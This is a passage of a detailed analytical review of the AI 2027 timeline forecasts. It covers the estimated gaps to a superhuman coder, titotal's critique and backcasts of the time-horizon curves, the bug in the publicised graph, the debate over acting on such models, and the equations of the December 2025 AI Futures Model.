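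The milestone's line counts are also about twice what the forecasters' scaling assumption implies. A saturating RE-Bench solution changes about 250 lines, in files that total about 500. The forecasters assumed that both numbers grow in proportion to task length, and a month of work is 20 times as long as eight hours. That gives about 5,000 changed lines, in files that total about 10,000.

#### Engineering complexity

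Real AI companies have huge codebases, and changing one part can break another. Lifland guessed that doubling the number of changed lines and making the files 25 times larger would together be about as hard as a fourfold increase in both. A fourfold increase is two doublings, which would take six months. He halved the estimate because AI would handle more code sooner if the tasks weren't also getting harder in other ways, and Jurkovic agreed.

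titotal noticed that this calculation still uses a three-month doubling time, although in runs with shrinking doublings the pace should be faster by then. titotal counted eight doublings since saturation and got 1.2 months. Only six doublings separate 2.5 hours from a month of work, which gives about 1.6 months, but the inconsistency is real. Correcting it would make the gap smaller.

FutureSearch's forecasters thought an AI might need to understand a million lines of code to make the right changes. They also doubted that finding a bug in a large program gets harder at the same rate as writing a new program.

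#### Feedback loops

An AI working on RE-Bench can check its score at any time. FutureSearch's forecasters noted that AI agents did so 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with 3.4 times for the human experts, and that much of the agents' progress came from adjusting settings and looking at the result. In real engineering, somebody may ask for a more reliable training system and leave the engineer to work out what that means.

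Lifland multiplied three guesses. He guessed that removing Best-of-K would set AI back by 1 to 18 months. He thought this would cover only 5% to 50% of the distance to tasks that are very hard to evaluate, so he scaled the figure up. He also thought AI would already have covered 50% to 90% of that distance while learning to do month-long projects, so he scaled the figure down. Lifland asked OpenAI's o3-mini to combine the guesses, and it gave 0.8 to 45 months, which seemed about right to him. The result is correct if the second factor runs from 2 to 20, as 5% to 50% implies. In his written reasoning, Lifland used 2 to 10, which would give a median of about four months instead of six.

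Jurkovic's median of three months is harder to justify. He estimated that Best-of-K was worth four to eight months of progress and made up about a third of the gap, so the whole gap would be 12 to 24 months. He expected AI to have closed half of it already, which leaves 6 to 12 months. He also looked at how much later AIs reached a given success rate on METR's messy tasks than on its tidier ones. The delay was 15 months for tasks of under an hour and seven months for longer tasks. His median is lower than all of these figures, and the only reason he gave for going lower was that training on tasks with clear scores might carry over well to tasks without them.

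Later evidence favours a larger gap. Redwood Research's estimates imply a 40- to 60-fold difference between easily checked tasks and companies' internal work. At three months per doubling, that difference would take 16 to 18 months to close, which is near FutureSearch's figure. The comparison isn't exact, because internal work is also harder in ways that the forecasters counted under other gaps.

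#### Parallel projects and specialization

All the forecasters expected these two gaps to be small. An AI that can manage a codebase of half a million lines without tests has probably learned most of what it needs to handle several codebases at once. Specialization should be quick because companies can train an AI further on their own projects, which resemble the tasks AIs are already best at.

#### Cost and speed

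Lifland's figure of 6.9 months contains the mistake about speed and copies that he corrected in December 2025. He had assumed that AI would get cheaper mostly by finishing tasks sooner. An AI that finishes in a thirtieth of the time, at the same price per second, is both 30 times faster and 30 times cheaper per task, so he treated both conditions as met. But each copy still costs the same per second to run, so the same budget doesn't pay for any extra copies.

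The corrected reasoning gives about 9 to 22 months, a range that includes FutureSearch's 13.5 months. FutureSearch's forecasters had asked how long AI would take to become 30 times cheaper, which is about ten and a half months if prices fall 50-fold each year. They had also considered a harsher case, a 180-fold improvement with prices falling only tenfold a year, which would take more than two years.

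Jurkovic thought the first capable systems might have to become 10 to 100 times cheaper before they cost less than an engineer. He estimated that prices were falling tenfold a year, so that would take one to two years. He seems to have settled on six months because he also thought companies might keep their models cheap from the start.

### Adding up the gaps

Lifland's medians add up to three and a half years of progress, Jurkovic's to almost three years and FutureSearch's to more than six. These sums are useful for comparing the forecasters, but none is a median forecast of the total. Suppose two gaps are each equally likely to take 1, 3 or 9 months. Each has a median of 3, so the medians add up to 6. If the gaps are independent, the nine possible totals are 2, 4, 4, 6, 10, 10, 12, 12 and 18, and their median is 10. The median total is higher than the sum of the medians because one long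 gap makes the total long even if the other is short.

The forecasters gave the gaps in the simulation a correlation of 0.7. For each run, the code draws a set of correlated random numbers, turns each into a percentile, and looks up the size of the corresponding gap at that percentile. In the example with two gaps, if they were perfectly correlated, the total could only be 2, 6 or 18 months. The median would fall back to 6, but the chance of an 18-month wait would rise from one in nine to one in three. Correlation therefore keeps the typical total closer to the sum of the medians but makes very long waits more common.

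The totals also leave out AI's help with research. Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was December 2028, only about two years after his median for saturation.

### FutureSearch's case for a later date

FutureSearch's total is 32 months longer than Lifland's. The largest differences are in feedback loops (12 months), unknowns (9), engineering complexity (8) and cost and speed (nearly 7). However, FutureSearch's estimate for the time horizon gap is about five months shorter than Lifland's.

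Dan Schwarz of FutureSearch explained the disagreement in *Superhuman coding in AI 2027: not so fast* (2025). He endorsed the method and roughly accepted the forecast for RE-Bench, so he disagreed almost entirely about the gaps. He thought a 20,000-line change to a large codebase was a different kind of task from a small change, and that a trend based on small changes is weak evidence about large ones. If AI companies needed new training methods for such work, they might have to produce artificial examples of good large changes, and getting that to work could take a long time.

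The biggest disagreement was about feedback. Schwarz argued that if a task takes a person six months, it is hard to imagine a company taking much less than six months to build an AI that can do it, because people would need about that long to produce examples or check the AI's results. This is a serious difficulty for training on whole projects, but the argument depends on AI having to learn long projects from long examples. If skills learned on shorter tasks carry over, as Lifland expected, the company can avoid much of that wait.

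Schwarz expected the price of running a model of a given ability to fall about tenfold a year rather than keep falling at Epoch AI's faster rate. The extra time for unknowns mainly covered teamwork among agents. Even when people have chosen the research direction, agents working together to speed up a piece of code must decide which approach to try first, which agent does what, and how to combine the results.

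With these larger gaps, FutureSearch's median was January 2032 in the model and November 2033 overall.

A year later, FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) moved the forecast from 2032 to 2031. It cited events that resembled the AI 2027 story, including Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon and the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic said had emerged from general improvements in coding and reasoning. FutureSearch still considered its original obstacles real but was less sure they would slow AI development much. The update did not revise the size of any gap. A political dispute is weak evidence of how soon AI will manage a vague engineering project, and finding software flaws is easier to check than most engineering. The change therefore seems to reflect a general loss of confidence in a late date rather than a correction to the model.

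### New gaps behind the old ones

A list of gaps can only include those that somebody has thought of. Soon after publication, a reader objected that such forecasts have a poor record because people are bad at working out which abilities a job requires, and they discover more gaps once AI closes the ones on the list. The reader added that the list left out the ability to come up with new ideas, which is what critics most often say AI lacks.

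Lifland answered that a superhuman coder doesn't much need that ability, and that AIs already had some of it. He also thought earlier benchmarks had been more obviously far from real work than RE-Bench. But he agreed that the history was a warning, since people once thought a machine would need general intelligence to play chess well.

The model allows extra time for unknown gaps. Lifland added 5.5 months, or 13% of his total, and Jurkovic added 3 months. Those allowances are small if past lists of gaps were as incomplete as the reader believed. FutureSearch added more, 14.7 months, though its figure is just as much a guess.

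Results from late 2026 support the reader's point about new ideas. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked recent models to invent a training method as good as one that researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The models' best attempts achieved 15% of the published method's improvement, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. This result matters more for what happens after a superhuman coder arrives. It doesn't count directly against the forecast, since a superhuman coder only has to carry out experiments.

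A second result, which bears more closely on coding, comes from *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, December 2026), which scored AI agents on 45 tasks contributed by about 60 AI researchers. The tasks ranged from choosing training data to making models run more cheaply, and a hidden test measured how far the agent had moved from a working baseline towards the best possible score. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, averaging 29.7%, but no model averaged more than 6.2% on the tasks about pre-training, the first and largest stage of training a model. The best possible score can be unachievable, such as a model that makes no errors, so 29.7% doesn't mean that AI is 70% short of a human expert. Still, agents that could beat expert solutions in two hours when improving a known program made little progress on pre-training, which is central to the work of the companies that a superhuman coder would have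 to serve.

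## How well the model's curves fit past data

The time-horizon curves can be checked against past data, unlike the guesses about gaps, which concern AIs that did not exist in April 2025. METR had published horizons for 11 models released since 2019, and a curve that describes how AI improves should roughly reproduce them when extended backwards. Forecasters call this test a backcast. Lifland and Jurkovic published their model without doing one, so titotal did it.

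### Running the curves backwards

titotal used Jurkovic's median inputs and included the assumed help from AI. The superexponential curve did not match the historical data at all. It bends upwards so sharply near 2025 that it makes earlier AIs look far more capable than they were. The exponential curve came closer but was still not a strong fit. titotal assumed that most of METR's data would fall within the model's 80% interval, but objected that the actual past should not be an edge case.

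The AI Futures Project repeated the test with Lifland's inputs. It also chose a typical exponential simulation run and a typical superexponential one. For each, it took the runs that reached a superhuman coder in the median month, calculated their median horizon at each date, and picked the run that stayed closest to that median. The results were similar, with a decent exponential fit and a poor superexponential one.

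The bug in the research multiplier caused most of the poor fit. When the model is run backwards, the faulty formula slows research towards half its 2024 pace, which lengthens every past doubling. This happened to improve the exponential curve's fit, because its doubling time of 4.5 months is much shorter than the seven months METR found for the whole period, and the false slowdown hid the difference. It made the superexponential curve fit worse, because that curve's doublings already take longer the further back one goes, and the bug lengthened them further.

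GPT-3, for example, was released in mid-2020 and has an 80% horizon of about 2 seconds in METR's data. The table shows the horizon each curve gives for that date, starting from 15 minutes in early 2025 and assuming a run that requires 60 2024-months.

| | With the bug | With the intended formula |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1 second | 0.1 seconds |
| Superexponential | 10 seconds | 4 seconds |

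The AI Futures Project saw the same reversal when it fixed the code and reran the full comparison. The superexponential curve now fitted much better. The exponential curve fitted the three earliest models substantially worse, but it fitted models from 2024 onward better. The project wrote that the good superexponential fit was "in significant part due to luck", because nobody had tested it before publication, which would have exposed the bug.

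titotal's criticism that the curve fits past data poorly is correct for the model as published, but not for the corrected superexponential curve. The exponential runs, about half the total, now fit poorly. The project defends them by arguing that if the trend did speed up in 2024, a curve based on the new pace shouldn't match much older data. That is reasonable, but it also means the older data don't support those runs. The 10% of runs in which each doubling takes longer than the last also fit poorly, which the forecasters had not considered when they chose that percentage.

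The project gives little weight to models before GPT-3.5 because METR measured them on a separate set of very short tasks, and it doubts that GPT-3 had a meaningful 80% horizon at all. Later points are also doubtful. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so an apparent bend in that range could come from METR's tasks and not from the AIs. But the oldest models separate the curves most clearly, so setting them aside leaves very little data to test a curve against.

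Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, argued in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* that the superexponential curves describe something that has yet to happen, so nobody should expect them to match past data unless the forecasters had designed them to. This defence suits the May 2025 version of the model, in which doubling times can start shrinking at longer horizons, but not the original, in which they start shrinking at a 15-minute horizon only because the simulation starts there.

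### Two curves that agree until 2025

titotal then fitted curves directly to METR's points. One followed the forecast's own rule without AI help. The best fit started from 9.5 minutes, with a first doubling of 4.6 months and each later doubling 8.4% shorter than the last. Those values are close to the 4.5 months and 10% that the forecasters had chosen largely by judgement.

The other curve, which titotal called "quadexp", adds a squared term to ordinary exponential growth. It can be written as

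$$H(t) = H_0 \times 2^{\,Bt + At^2}$$

with *t* in years, *H*₀ again 9.5 minutes, *B* = 2.17 and *A* = 0.1. The horizon doubles about 2.2 times a year at the start, and that pace rises by 0.2 doublings a year, every year. Both curves grow faster than exponentially, both have three fitted numbers, and titotal found the difference in fit negligible. The table shows the horizons they imply, counting from the start of the simulation in spring 2025.

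| Years from the start | Fitted superexponential | Quadexp |
|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0.8 seconds | 0.8 seconds |
| −3 | 11 seconds | 12 seconds |
| −1 | 2.0 minutes | 2.3 minutes |
| 0 | 9.5 minutes | 9.5 minutes |
| 2 | 15 hours | 4 hours |
| 3 | 4 months of work | 27 hours |
| 4 | 800 years of work | 5 weeks of work |
| 5 | infinite | 10 months of work |

The two curves never differ by more than about 15% over the six years of data, a gap far too small for METR's measurements to detect. Four years after the data ends, one curve predicts the time horizon of a superintelligence, while the other predicts that of a competent new employee.

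*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) helps to explain how curves so similar can end so differently. Suppose the speed at which a quantity grows depends only on its current size, so that *dH/dt* = *f*(*H*). The time it needs to become infinite is then

$$\int_{H_0}^{\infty} \frac{dH}{f(H)}$$

and this is finite only if *f* rises fast enough all the way up. Under the forecast's rule, *f* is proportional to a power of *H*. The power is 1.15 if each doubling is 10% shorter than the last, and 1.13 for titotal's fitted version. Any power above 1 makes the integral finite. For quadexp, *f* grows roughly like *H* times the square root of log *H*, and the integral has no limit. Even *H* log *H*, which produces doubly exponential growth, never reaches infinity. As the paper points out, a singularity depends on the whole of *f*, and no local property such as an upward bend is enough to produce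 one. Better measurements between one second and 15 minutes would therefore not have told the forecasters which kind of curve they were on.

The strongest criticism of the functional form is that its faster-than-exponential curves always reach infinity on a definite date. The model therefore can't represent the view that AI progress will keep speeding up while the horizon stays finite. Lifland and Kokotajlo left that possibility out because they argued that an AI better than people at everything would have an infinite horizon, and they found quadexp less plausible than their own curve. But the fit to past data adds no support for their choice, so it depends entirely on that argument. METR (2026) took a similar view of the replacement model. It called the argument for eventual superexponential growth a good one, but warned that the dates are highly sensitive to exactly how superexponential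 the growth is, "which we have little data on".

### From 2026 to never

titotal went on to draw six curves, each with a plausible story behind it. The table gives the dates on which they reach the two forecasters' thresholds.

| Curve | Assumption | Jurkovic's threshold | Lifland's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperexponential | Each doubling is 20% shorter than the last, and the early models do not count | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
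| AI 2027 | The forecast's superexponential curve, with AI help and Jurkovic's medians | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| New normal | The 2024–2025 pace continues unchanged | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Quadexp | Progress speeds up slowly, as it has since 2019 | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's trend | The 2019–2025 pace continues, and the recent burst is noise or a one-time gain | 2031 | 2035 |
| Last gasp | Progress follows an S-curve and stalls at 10 hours | never | never |

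titotal endorsed none of these and did not consider them equally likely. The 10-hour ceiling, for example, was arbitrary. Five of the six give a superhuman coder within about ten years, but titotal put that down to what they have in common. All five assume that current trends continue, that a superhuman coder is possible in the near future, and that METR's time horizons are a reasonable measure of progress.

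Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) have since supported the "last gasp" curve in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* They fitted an S-curve to METR's data and found that its steepest point had already passed, whereas METR had put that point far in the future. A few weeks later, Redwood Research judged that AI was already well into superexponential growth on easily checked software tasks. The two disagree partly because they consider different tasks, and neither is conclusive. S-curves fitted to early data have a poor record here, as RE-Bench scores soon rose well past the ceiling set by titotal's fitting algorithm.

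In 2026, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* compared four curve shapes: one with steady exponential growth, two that can accelerate, and one with a ceiling. It found that forecasts depend heavily on the choice of shape and that even the larger dataset offers little help in choosing. At the time, METR's plot ended in May 2026 with Claude Mythos, before most of titotal's curves separate widely.

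Even the current pace can depend on small choices. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 with an 80% horizon of 26 minutes. Counting from the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February, that implies a doubling time of about seven months, which is METR's slow long-term trend. Counting from the forecast's publication in April, when the simulation starts, the AI Futures Project got about four months. (It seems to have miscounted the time between April and August, and the figure should be a little over five.)

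The basic difficulty is the length of the extrapolation. Time horizons doubled about nine times between GPT-3, at 2 seconds, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 15 minutes. Jurkovic's threshold is ten doublings beyond Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Lifland's is sixteen beyond it. Any curve fitted to the 11 data points must therefore be extrapolated over more doublings than the data cover. This applies to every forecast based on the trend, including METR's straight line, and the AI Futures Project did not dispute it. It liked titotal's six curves and said they would have been suitable for its own blog.

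titotal concluded that the forecasters had picked "one very narrow slice" of the possibilities. That is fair about the shape of the curve but less so about the dates. Lifland's 80% interval for time-horizon-extension ran from 2025 to 2039, which covers every finite date in the table.

titotal also thought the model had too many parameters for so few points. The full equation for the superexponential curve with AI help needs at least six, and the cost, speed and release adjustments bring the total to about nine. Mowshowitz replied that many of these are not free parameters, because nobody chose them to fit METR's data. He is right that the forecasters did not overfit the data in the usual sense. They took most of the values from other evidence or from their own judgement, which leaves the opposite problem: the data barely constrain them. One reader said that if the result is very sensitive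 to the inputs and the forecaster picks whichever inputs feel right, the forecaster might as well draw the graph by hand. Lifland answered that he had tried not to tune the inputs to his existing beliefs, though he probably had to some extent.

### The publicised graph

The AI 2027 website showed METR's data with a superexponential curve running through them to a superhuman coder in March 2027. This is the best-known curve from AI 2027, but it did not come from the timelines model. Scott Alexander, who wrote the story's text and the blog Astral Codex Ten, and Kokotajlo shared versions of it when OpenAI released new models. Alexander was pleased that the results landed on "the faster curve we predicted". Kokotajlo said it was much too early to tell, but that the new data seemed consistent with the superexponential prediction.

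titotal spent several weeks asking the team about this graph and found a series of problems. The caption gave each doubling as 15% easier than the last, while the model used 10%. The graph showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15. It left out GPT-2 and GPT-3, which the team said had horizons too short to be meaningful. titotal asked why 2 seconds should be meaningless when GPT-3.5's 8 seconds was not, and showed that adding the missing models made the curve look worse. Alexander had also posted a version that labelled 50% horizons as 80% horizons, and corrected it when titotal pointed this out.

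The graph was not labelled with a forecaster or a set of inputs, and the published code could not have produced it. Lifland confirmed that it was only meant to give a rough sense of the model. His simplified curve left out AI's help with research and used the faster 15% rate as a crude substitute. He set it to reach a superhuman coder at about the right time. After titotal's questions, he plotted actual simulation runs that reached the milestone in March 2027, and agreed that the published curve did not represent them.

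The code for the graph also had a bug. titotal had noticed that the steps on the graph did not shrink by a constant 15%. Going from 8 to 16 seconds took about a year and a half, but going from 16 to 30 seconds took only a year. Months later the AI Futures Project found that the code made each doubling of the *logarithm* of the horizon 15% easier, instead of each doubling of the horizon. If the horizon is in seconds, doubling its logarithm takes it from 8 seconds to 64, and doubling it again takes it to more than an hour. Only a few such steps fit between 8 seconds and several years, so the curve had a different shape from the one the caption described. It rose faster during 2025 than almost all real runs, then met them again at the start of 2027.

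The team apologised for the bug and for not using a real run from the model. Lifland had meant to replace the curve before publication but ran out of time. The team corrected the 15-minute point in July 2025 and later published a revised graph that shows the original curve alongside real runs. They still thought titotal exaggerated the problem, because the graph was never presented as model output and most people would have assumed it showed the path of the story.

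The project also argued that the mistake had understated its case. The published curve was higher in 2025 than the model's typical run, so new AIs that only matched the curve were ahead of the model. This is correct for the new results, but the missing early models and the misplaced point made the curve's fit to *past* data look better than it was, and readers were bound to take that fit as a reason to trust the forecast. The project accepted that the new results were minor evidence, and mostly about the speed of doublings, not about whether they were getting faster. These faults affected only the graph, which was not an input to the simulation, so correcting it changed none of the forecast's dates.

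### Should anyone act on such a model?

titotal has no objection to toy models or to science fiction. The complaint is about presenting a toy model as rigorous research, attaching it to a story and promoting it on podcasts, after which people base life decisions on it, as titotal had seen some do. A physicist would want a model to have either strong conceptual justification or a good match with existing data before anyone relied on it, and titotal thought this one had neither. titotal declined to offer an alternative forecast, expecting that more precise dates would only make people overconfident, and recommended plans that would work however AI develops.

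The AI Futures Project replied that it had never asked anyone to trust the model completely. It said that the future of AI is less well understood than the systems physicists study, and that the alternative to modelling is intuition, or "vibes". It thought using both was better than using intuition alone. The project compared its work to war games about Taiwan, which help planners prepare although nobody expects them to predict a war. Publishing a flawed model also lets other people see the reasoning and find mistakes, and the project had offered bounties for finding them.

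Lifland mainly argued that nobody can avoid having a forecast. Law school, for example, costs a lot now and brings benefits over a career. People who ignore AI because it is speculative are in effect assuming that it won't transform legal work for decades, while those who avoid any large commitment because the future is uncertain are assuming that it might do so soon. Lifland agreed with titotal about preferring robust plans, but found the advice hard to apply without numbers. Someone extremely uncertain could give each of the next thousand years an equal chance, or could give some weight to AI companies' researchers, many of whom expect rapid progress, and would make very different plans in each case.

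Kokotajlo cited two other forecasts to show that large corrections are normal in this field. A forecaster at OpenAI had a median estimate that running transformative AI would take eight to ten orders of magnitude more computation than running GPT-4, which Kokotajlo thought was badly wrong. Correcting some key inputs to Tom Davidson's model of AI takeoff moved its median from about 2040 to about 2030. These examples suggest that the AI Futures Project was not unusually careless, but they also support titotal, because if fixing a few inputs can move a respected model's median by a decade, people should be slow to rely on the median of any such model.

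Mowshowitz sided with the forecasters on the main question but accepted many of the criticisms. He agreed that the model understated its uncertainty, that the research multiplier gave wrong values for the past, and that the estimates of the gaps were mostly guesswork. He thought these problems changed the dates but not the basic claim that AI speeds up its own development. His own median was substantially later than 2027. He thought titotal was holding the forecast to the standards of physics, which no forecast involving human behaviour could meet, and that most other claims about the future of AI would fail much faster under the same scrutiny.

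When Mowshowitz remarked that the forecast could be wrong in either direction, a reader pointed out that the possible errors differ in size. If a superhuman coder is expected within about two years, it could arrive decades late but at most about two years early. The corrections to the model fit this pattern, moving the median more than two years later.

The economist Tyler Cowen saw the episode as proof that warnings about AI need traditional peer review. Mowshowitz answered that titotal's critique was the peer review, and that it had worked. The same reader was not convinced, because journals review work before they publish it, and most people who will ever read AI 2027 had read it before anyone corrected the model. Nearly a million people visited the site in the first few weeks, and the bounties found serious errors too late for most of them.

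Another reader, who works on AI policy, admired the critique but disputed its advice. This reader argued that most people do almost nothing in response to AI, which is also a bet, and that someone who saves a little less or takes a job in AI safety will be fine if progress is slow. In policy, the reader added, no plan may suit every timeline. A person who expects general AI within a few years might join the current administration now, while one who expects it in 30 years might spend a decade gaining expertise, and a compromise could serve neither case well. Others doubted that a rough model is always better than none, citing the economist Paul Samuelson's repeated predictions that the Soviet economy would overtake the American one.

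Whether the model is good enough depends on how precisely someone needs to know the date. The corrections to time-horizon-extension nearly halved the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 but left it substantial, so both versions would give the same answer about whether the possibility is worth preparing for. They would give different answers to someone choosing between a plan for 2027 and a plan for 2030, and titotal's objection stands for that purpose.

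## The replacement model of December 2025

Eight months after AI 2027 came out, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced time-horizon-extension and benchmarks-and-gaps with a single simulation. It still extends METR's trend in time horizons, but it calculates how much AI helps with research from the share of coding tasks that AI can do, whereas the old models interpolated between two guessed multipliers.

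### Why one model replaced two

The April forecasts were not very consistent with each other. Lifland's timelines models gave a superhuman coder a median progress multiplier of 8.5, while the companion forecast of what happens afterwards used 5. The new simulation uses one set of formulas from today's AIs to superintelligence, so both forecasts now rest on the same assumptions. It also leaves out RE-Bench, which Lifland and Kokotajlo had conceded might not belong in the old model.

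The AI Futures Project thought METR's straight-line extension left out AI's help with research, changes in how hard each doubling is, and the way limits on chips, energy and recruitment may slow growth. The April models had allowed for all of these, but more crudely.

Much of the new design comes from an older kind of forecast, which estimates how much computing power human-level AI would need and when somebody will have that much. Early versions based the first estimate on the human brain. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec used this method to predict human-level AI by 2010, and in 1999 he changed the date to 2040. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" added progress in algorithms and gave a median of 2050 for AI with at least the impact of the Industrial Revolution. Tom Davidson's takeoff model then treated research as a collection of tasks that AI takes over one after another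 as effective compute grows. The AI Futures Project kept Davidson's tasks but used METR's benchmark instead of the brain to estimate how much effective compute is enough.

### From superhuman coder to automated coder

The new model's main coding milestone is the automated coder, an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers. The simulation uses a more exact definition, in which the AI is placed in a leading company as it is today and runs on 5% of the company's computing power. The AI qualifies if the company could remove all its human coders and still work as fast as it would with those coders and no AI.

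The two versions describe the same threshold. When AI without people gets as much done as people without AI, a company forced to give up one of them has no reason to prefer either. If the AI improves any further, the company would choose to give up the people.

An automated coder only has to replace the company's existing staff. With the same 5%, a superhuman coder has to match the best engineer and, by Lifland's corrected calculation, supply 27,000 times as much labour. With his median inputs, the new model's date for a superhuman coder is December 2031. Across all his simulation runs, the median date for an automated coder is late 2030.

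Price still matters under the easier definition. In an example Lifland gave, AI could do all of a company's coding in 2031, but only at enormous expense. By 2035 it could do the same work within the budget. The automated coder would arrive in 2035 rather than 2031.

The change of target suits the new model. The simulation calculates how much work the AIs can do at each date, so it no longer needs a separate guess about speed and cost. It can also start its next stage once the company no longer needs human coders. In that stage, AI learns to choose experiments as well as the best human researcher.

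### How coding progress feeds back into research

Thomas Kwa, the first author of METR's paper on time horizons, found the documentation hard to follow. After spending about an hour with two of the forecasters to understand it, he wrote out the equations in the discussion of *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*. The central quantity is effective compute, *E*, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency, *S*. One of the forecasters estimated that effective compute grew 10,000-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5, over about 29 months.

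The forecasters enter the company's total computing power and human workforce for each year. In the model, the company divides its computing power in fixed proportions between training, experiments and running AI coders. Kwa asked why the company did not choose the best split. The forecasters replied that they had not worked out what "best" should mean and expected that choosing the best split would make little difference.

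Software efficiency improves according to

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = S^{1-\beta} \times Q \times X$$

where *X* is how many experiments the company gets through and *Q* is its research taste. The exponent β represents ideas getting harder to find. Dividing both sides by *S* gives a growth rate of *QX*/*S*<sup>β</sup>. With β at 0.315, the figure in the project's own takeoff calculation, a tenfold gain in efficiency roughly halves the growth that the same research effort produces.

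Experiments require both chips and code:

$$X = \left[w\,\big(C_{\text{exp}}^{\,0.65}\big)^{\rho} + (1-w)\,\big(L^{\,0.5}\big)^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

*C*<sub>exp</sub> is the computing power for experiments, *L* is coding labour, and *w* sets their relative importance. The exponents account for duplication and delay, so ten times the chips count as only 4.5 times as many, and a hundred times the coders count as only ten times as many. The median for ρ is about −0.155. A negative ρ means that neither input can fully replace the other, so with unlimited coders and a fixed number of chips, research would reach a top speed. The forecasters are very unsure how high that speed is, with a 90% interval from 2 to 201 times the present rate.

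The remaining step is to work out *L* when AI can do some coding tasks but not others. The model spreads the tasks along a line from 0 to 1 and combines the labour on each one:

$$L = \left[\int_0^1 G_i^{-2}\,di\right]^{-1/2}, \qquad G_i = N_i + \eta_i A_i$$

*N*<sub>i</sub> is the human labour on task *i*, *A*<sub>i</sub> is the computing power that AI coders use on it, and η<sub>i</sub> is how much labour each unit of that computing power supplies. η<sub>i</sub> is zero for any task that AI cannot yet do. Once effective compute reaches the level the task requires, η<sub>i</sub> takes a starting value and then grows.

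The exponent of −2 means that the tasks with the least labour limit total coding labour. Suppose AI supplies unlimited labour on half of the tasks. The people move to the other half, where each task now gets twice as much human work, and total coding labour becomes 2.8 times as large. Coding speed grows with the square root of coding labour, so coding goes 1.7 times as fast. If AI supplies unlimited labour on 90% of tasks, coding goes 5.6 times as fast. Automating the last tenth is very important because it removes the remaining human bottleneck.

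The forecasters estimated that using AI at the end of 2025 was like having 1.8 times as many software engineers. The square root of 1.8 is 1.34, so coding went about a third faster. With limited chips taken into account, Lifland's inputs imply that software research as a whole was only 1.1 times as fast.

Faster research raises software efficiency, which raises effective compute, which lets AI do more tasks. The share of tasks AI can do follows an S-curve against the logarithm of effective compute. The curve's default ceiling is 105%, because a curve with a ceiling of exactly 100% would never reach 100%. Research taste has little influence at this stage because AI replaces only the researchers it outperforms, starting with the weakest, so the company's average taste improves slowly at first.

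### How much effective compute an automated coder needs

The new model uses the time horizon only to set the effective compute at which AI can do every coding task. The simulation first estimates the effective compute behind each past AI by running a version of history in which people do all the research. This turns METR's graph of horizon against release date into a graph of horizon against effective compute. The simulation then extends the graph until the horizon is long enough for an automated coder, assuming that each doubling of the horizon requires *d* times as much growth in effective compute as the last.

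If the next doubling requires effective compute to grow by *D* powers of ten, the requirement is

$$\log_{10} E_{\text{AC}} = \log_{10} E_0 + D\,\frac{1-d^{\,n}}{1-d}, \qquad n = \log_2\left(\frac{H_{\text{AC}}}{H_0}\right)$$

where *E*₀ and *H*₀ are today's effective compute and horizon, and *H*<sub>AC</sub> is the horizon required. This is the geometric series of the April model with effective compute in place of time. Two points then fix the steepness of the automation curve: AI can do 100% of coding tasks at *E*<sub>AC</sub>, and its present share must match the forecasters' estimate of how much it helps already.

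| Input | Lifland's median, December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Present doubling time of the 80% horizon | 5.5 months |
| Doubling difficulty growth factor (*d*) | 0.92 |
| 80% horizon required for an automated coder | 125 years of work |
| Present coding uplift | equal to 1.8 times as many engineers |

The best AIs in late 2025 had a horizon of roughly half an hour, about 19 doublings short of Lifland's 125 years. With *d* at 0.92, those doublings require the same increase in effective compute as ten doublings would at today's requirement per doubling. At the pace between GPT-4 and GPT-5, that increase would be seven or eight orders of magnitude and take about four and a half years. With *d* at 1, the 19 doublings would require more than 14 orders of magnitude and take almost nine years.

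Kwa objected to the central role the model gave time horizons. He thought nobody had said clearly what a horizon of several years means. It could mean that an AI with a three-year horizon can replace a person on a three-year project if a manager gives it the usual feedback, or that it can do the project with less feedback than a person needs. He also called a 125-year horizon "complete overkill" for the point at which experiments and research taste become the bottleneck. One of the model's authors agreed that 125 years was too high and had set a lower figure for that reason.

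Another reader thought that, until automated coders are close, it would be better to plot horizons as a straight line against calendar time than against effective compute. Progress in computer chips up to 2010 followed the calendar slightly more closely than it followed cumulative investment. A reply cited Nagy and colleagues (2013), who compared the two approaches across 62 technologies and found cumulative production very slightly better. The difference is small because production usually grows exponentially, which makes the two approaches hard to tell apart. Their predictions diverge when investment slows, which the AI Futures Project expects around the end of the decade, so past data give little help with the years when the choice matters most.

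### Why the date moved by three to five years

To explain the change, the AI Futures Project compared the new model with the old time-horizon-extension model, setting every input to Lifland's median. The old model gives a superhuman coder in January 2027 if doublings get easier and in September 2028 if they do not, while the new model gives December 2031. The project then broke the larger difference, about five years, into its components.

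| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI gives less help before a superhuman coder exists | about 2 years |
| New estimates of other inputs, mostly for time horizons | about 1 year |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | about 1 year |
| Research needs computing power for experiments as well as labour | about 1 year |

The largest change has two parts. The new model includes diminishing returns to research, which the forecasters had unknowingly left out of the original, and it assumes AI gives less help at intermediate stages. When AI takes over tasks one at a time and people remain the bottleneck on the rest, most of the benefit arrives near the end. The project attributes half of this second difference to the bug in the multiplier and half to the method Lifland had intended to use, which was still more optimistic than the new model.

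Slower real-world AI progress explains only a small part of the delay. The 80% horizon had grown more slowly than Lifland's April median, which accounts for 0.6 of a year. That figure doesn't include some evidence of faster progress: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had done well on the 50% horizon. The rest of the delay came mainly from the forecasters correcting their own reasoning.

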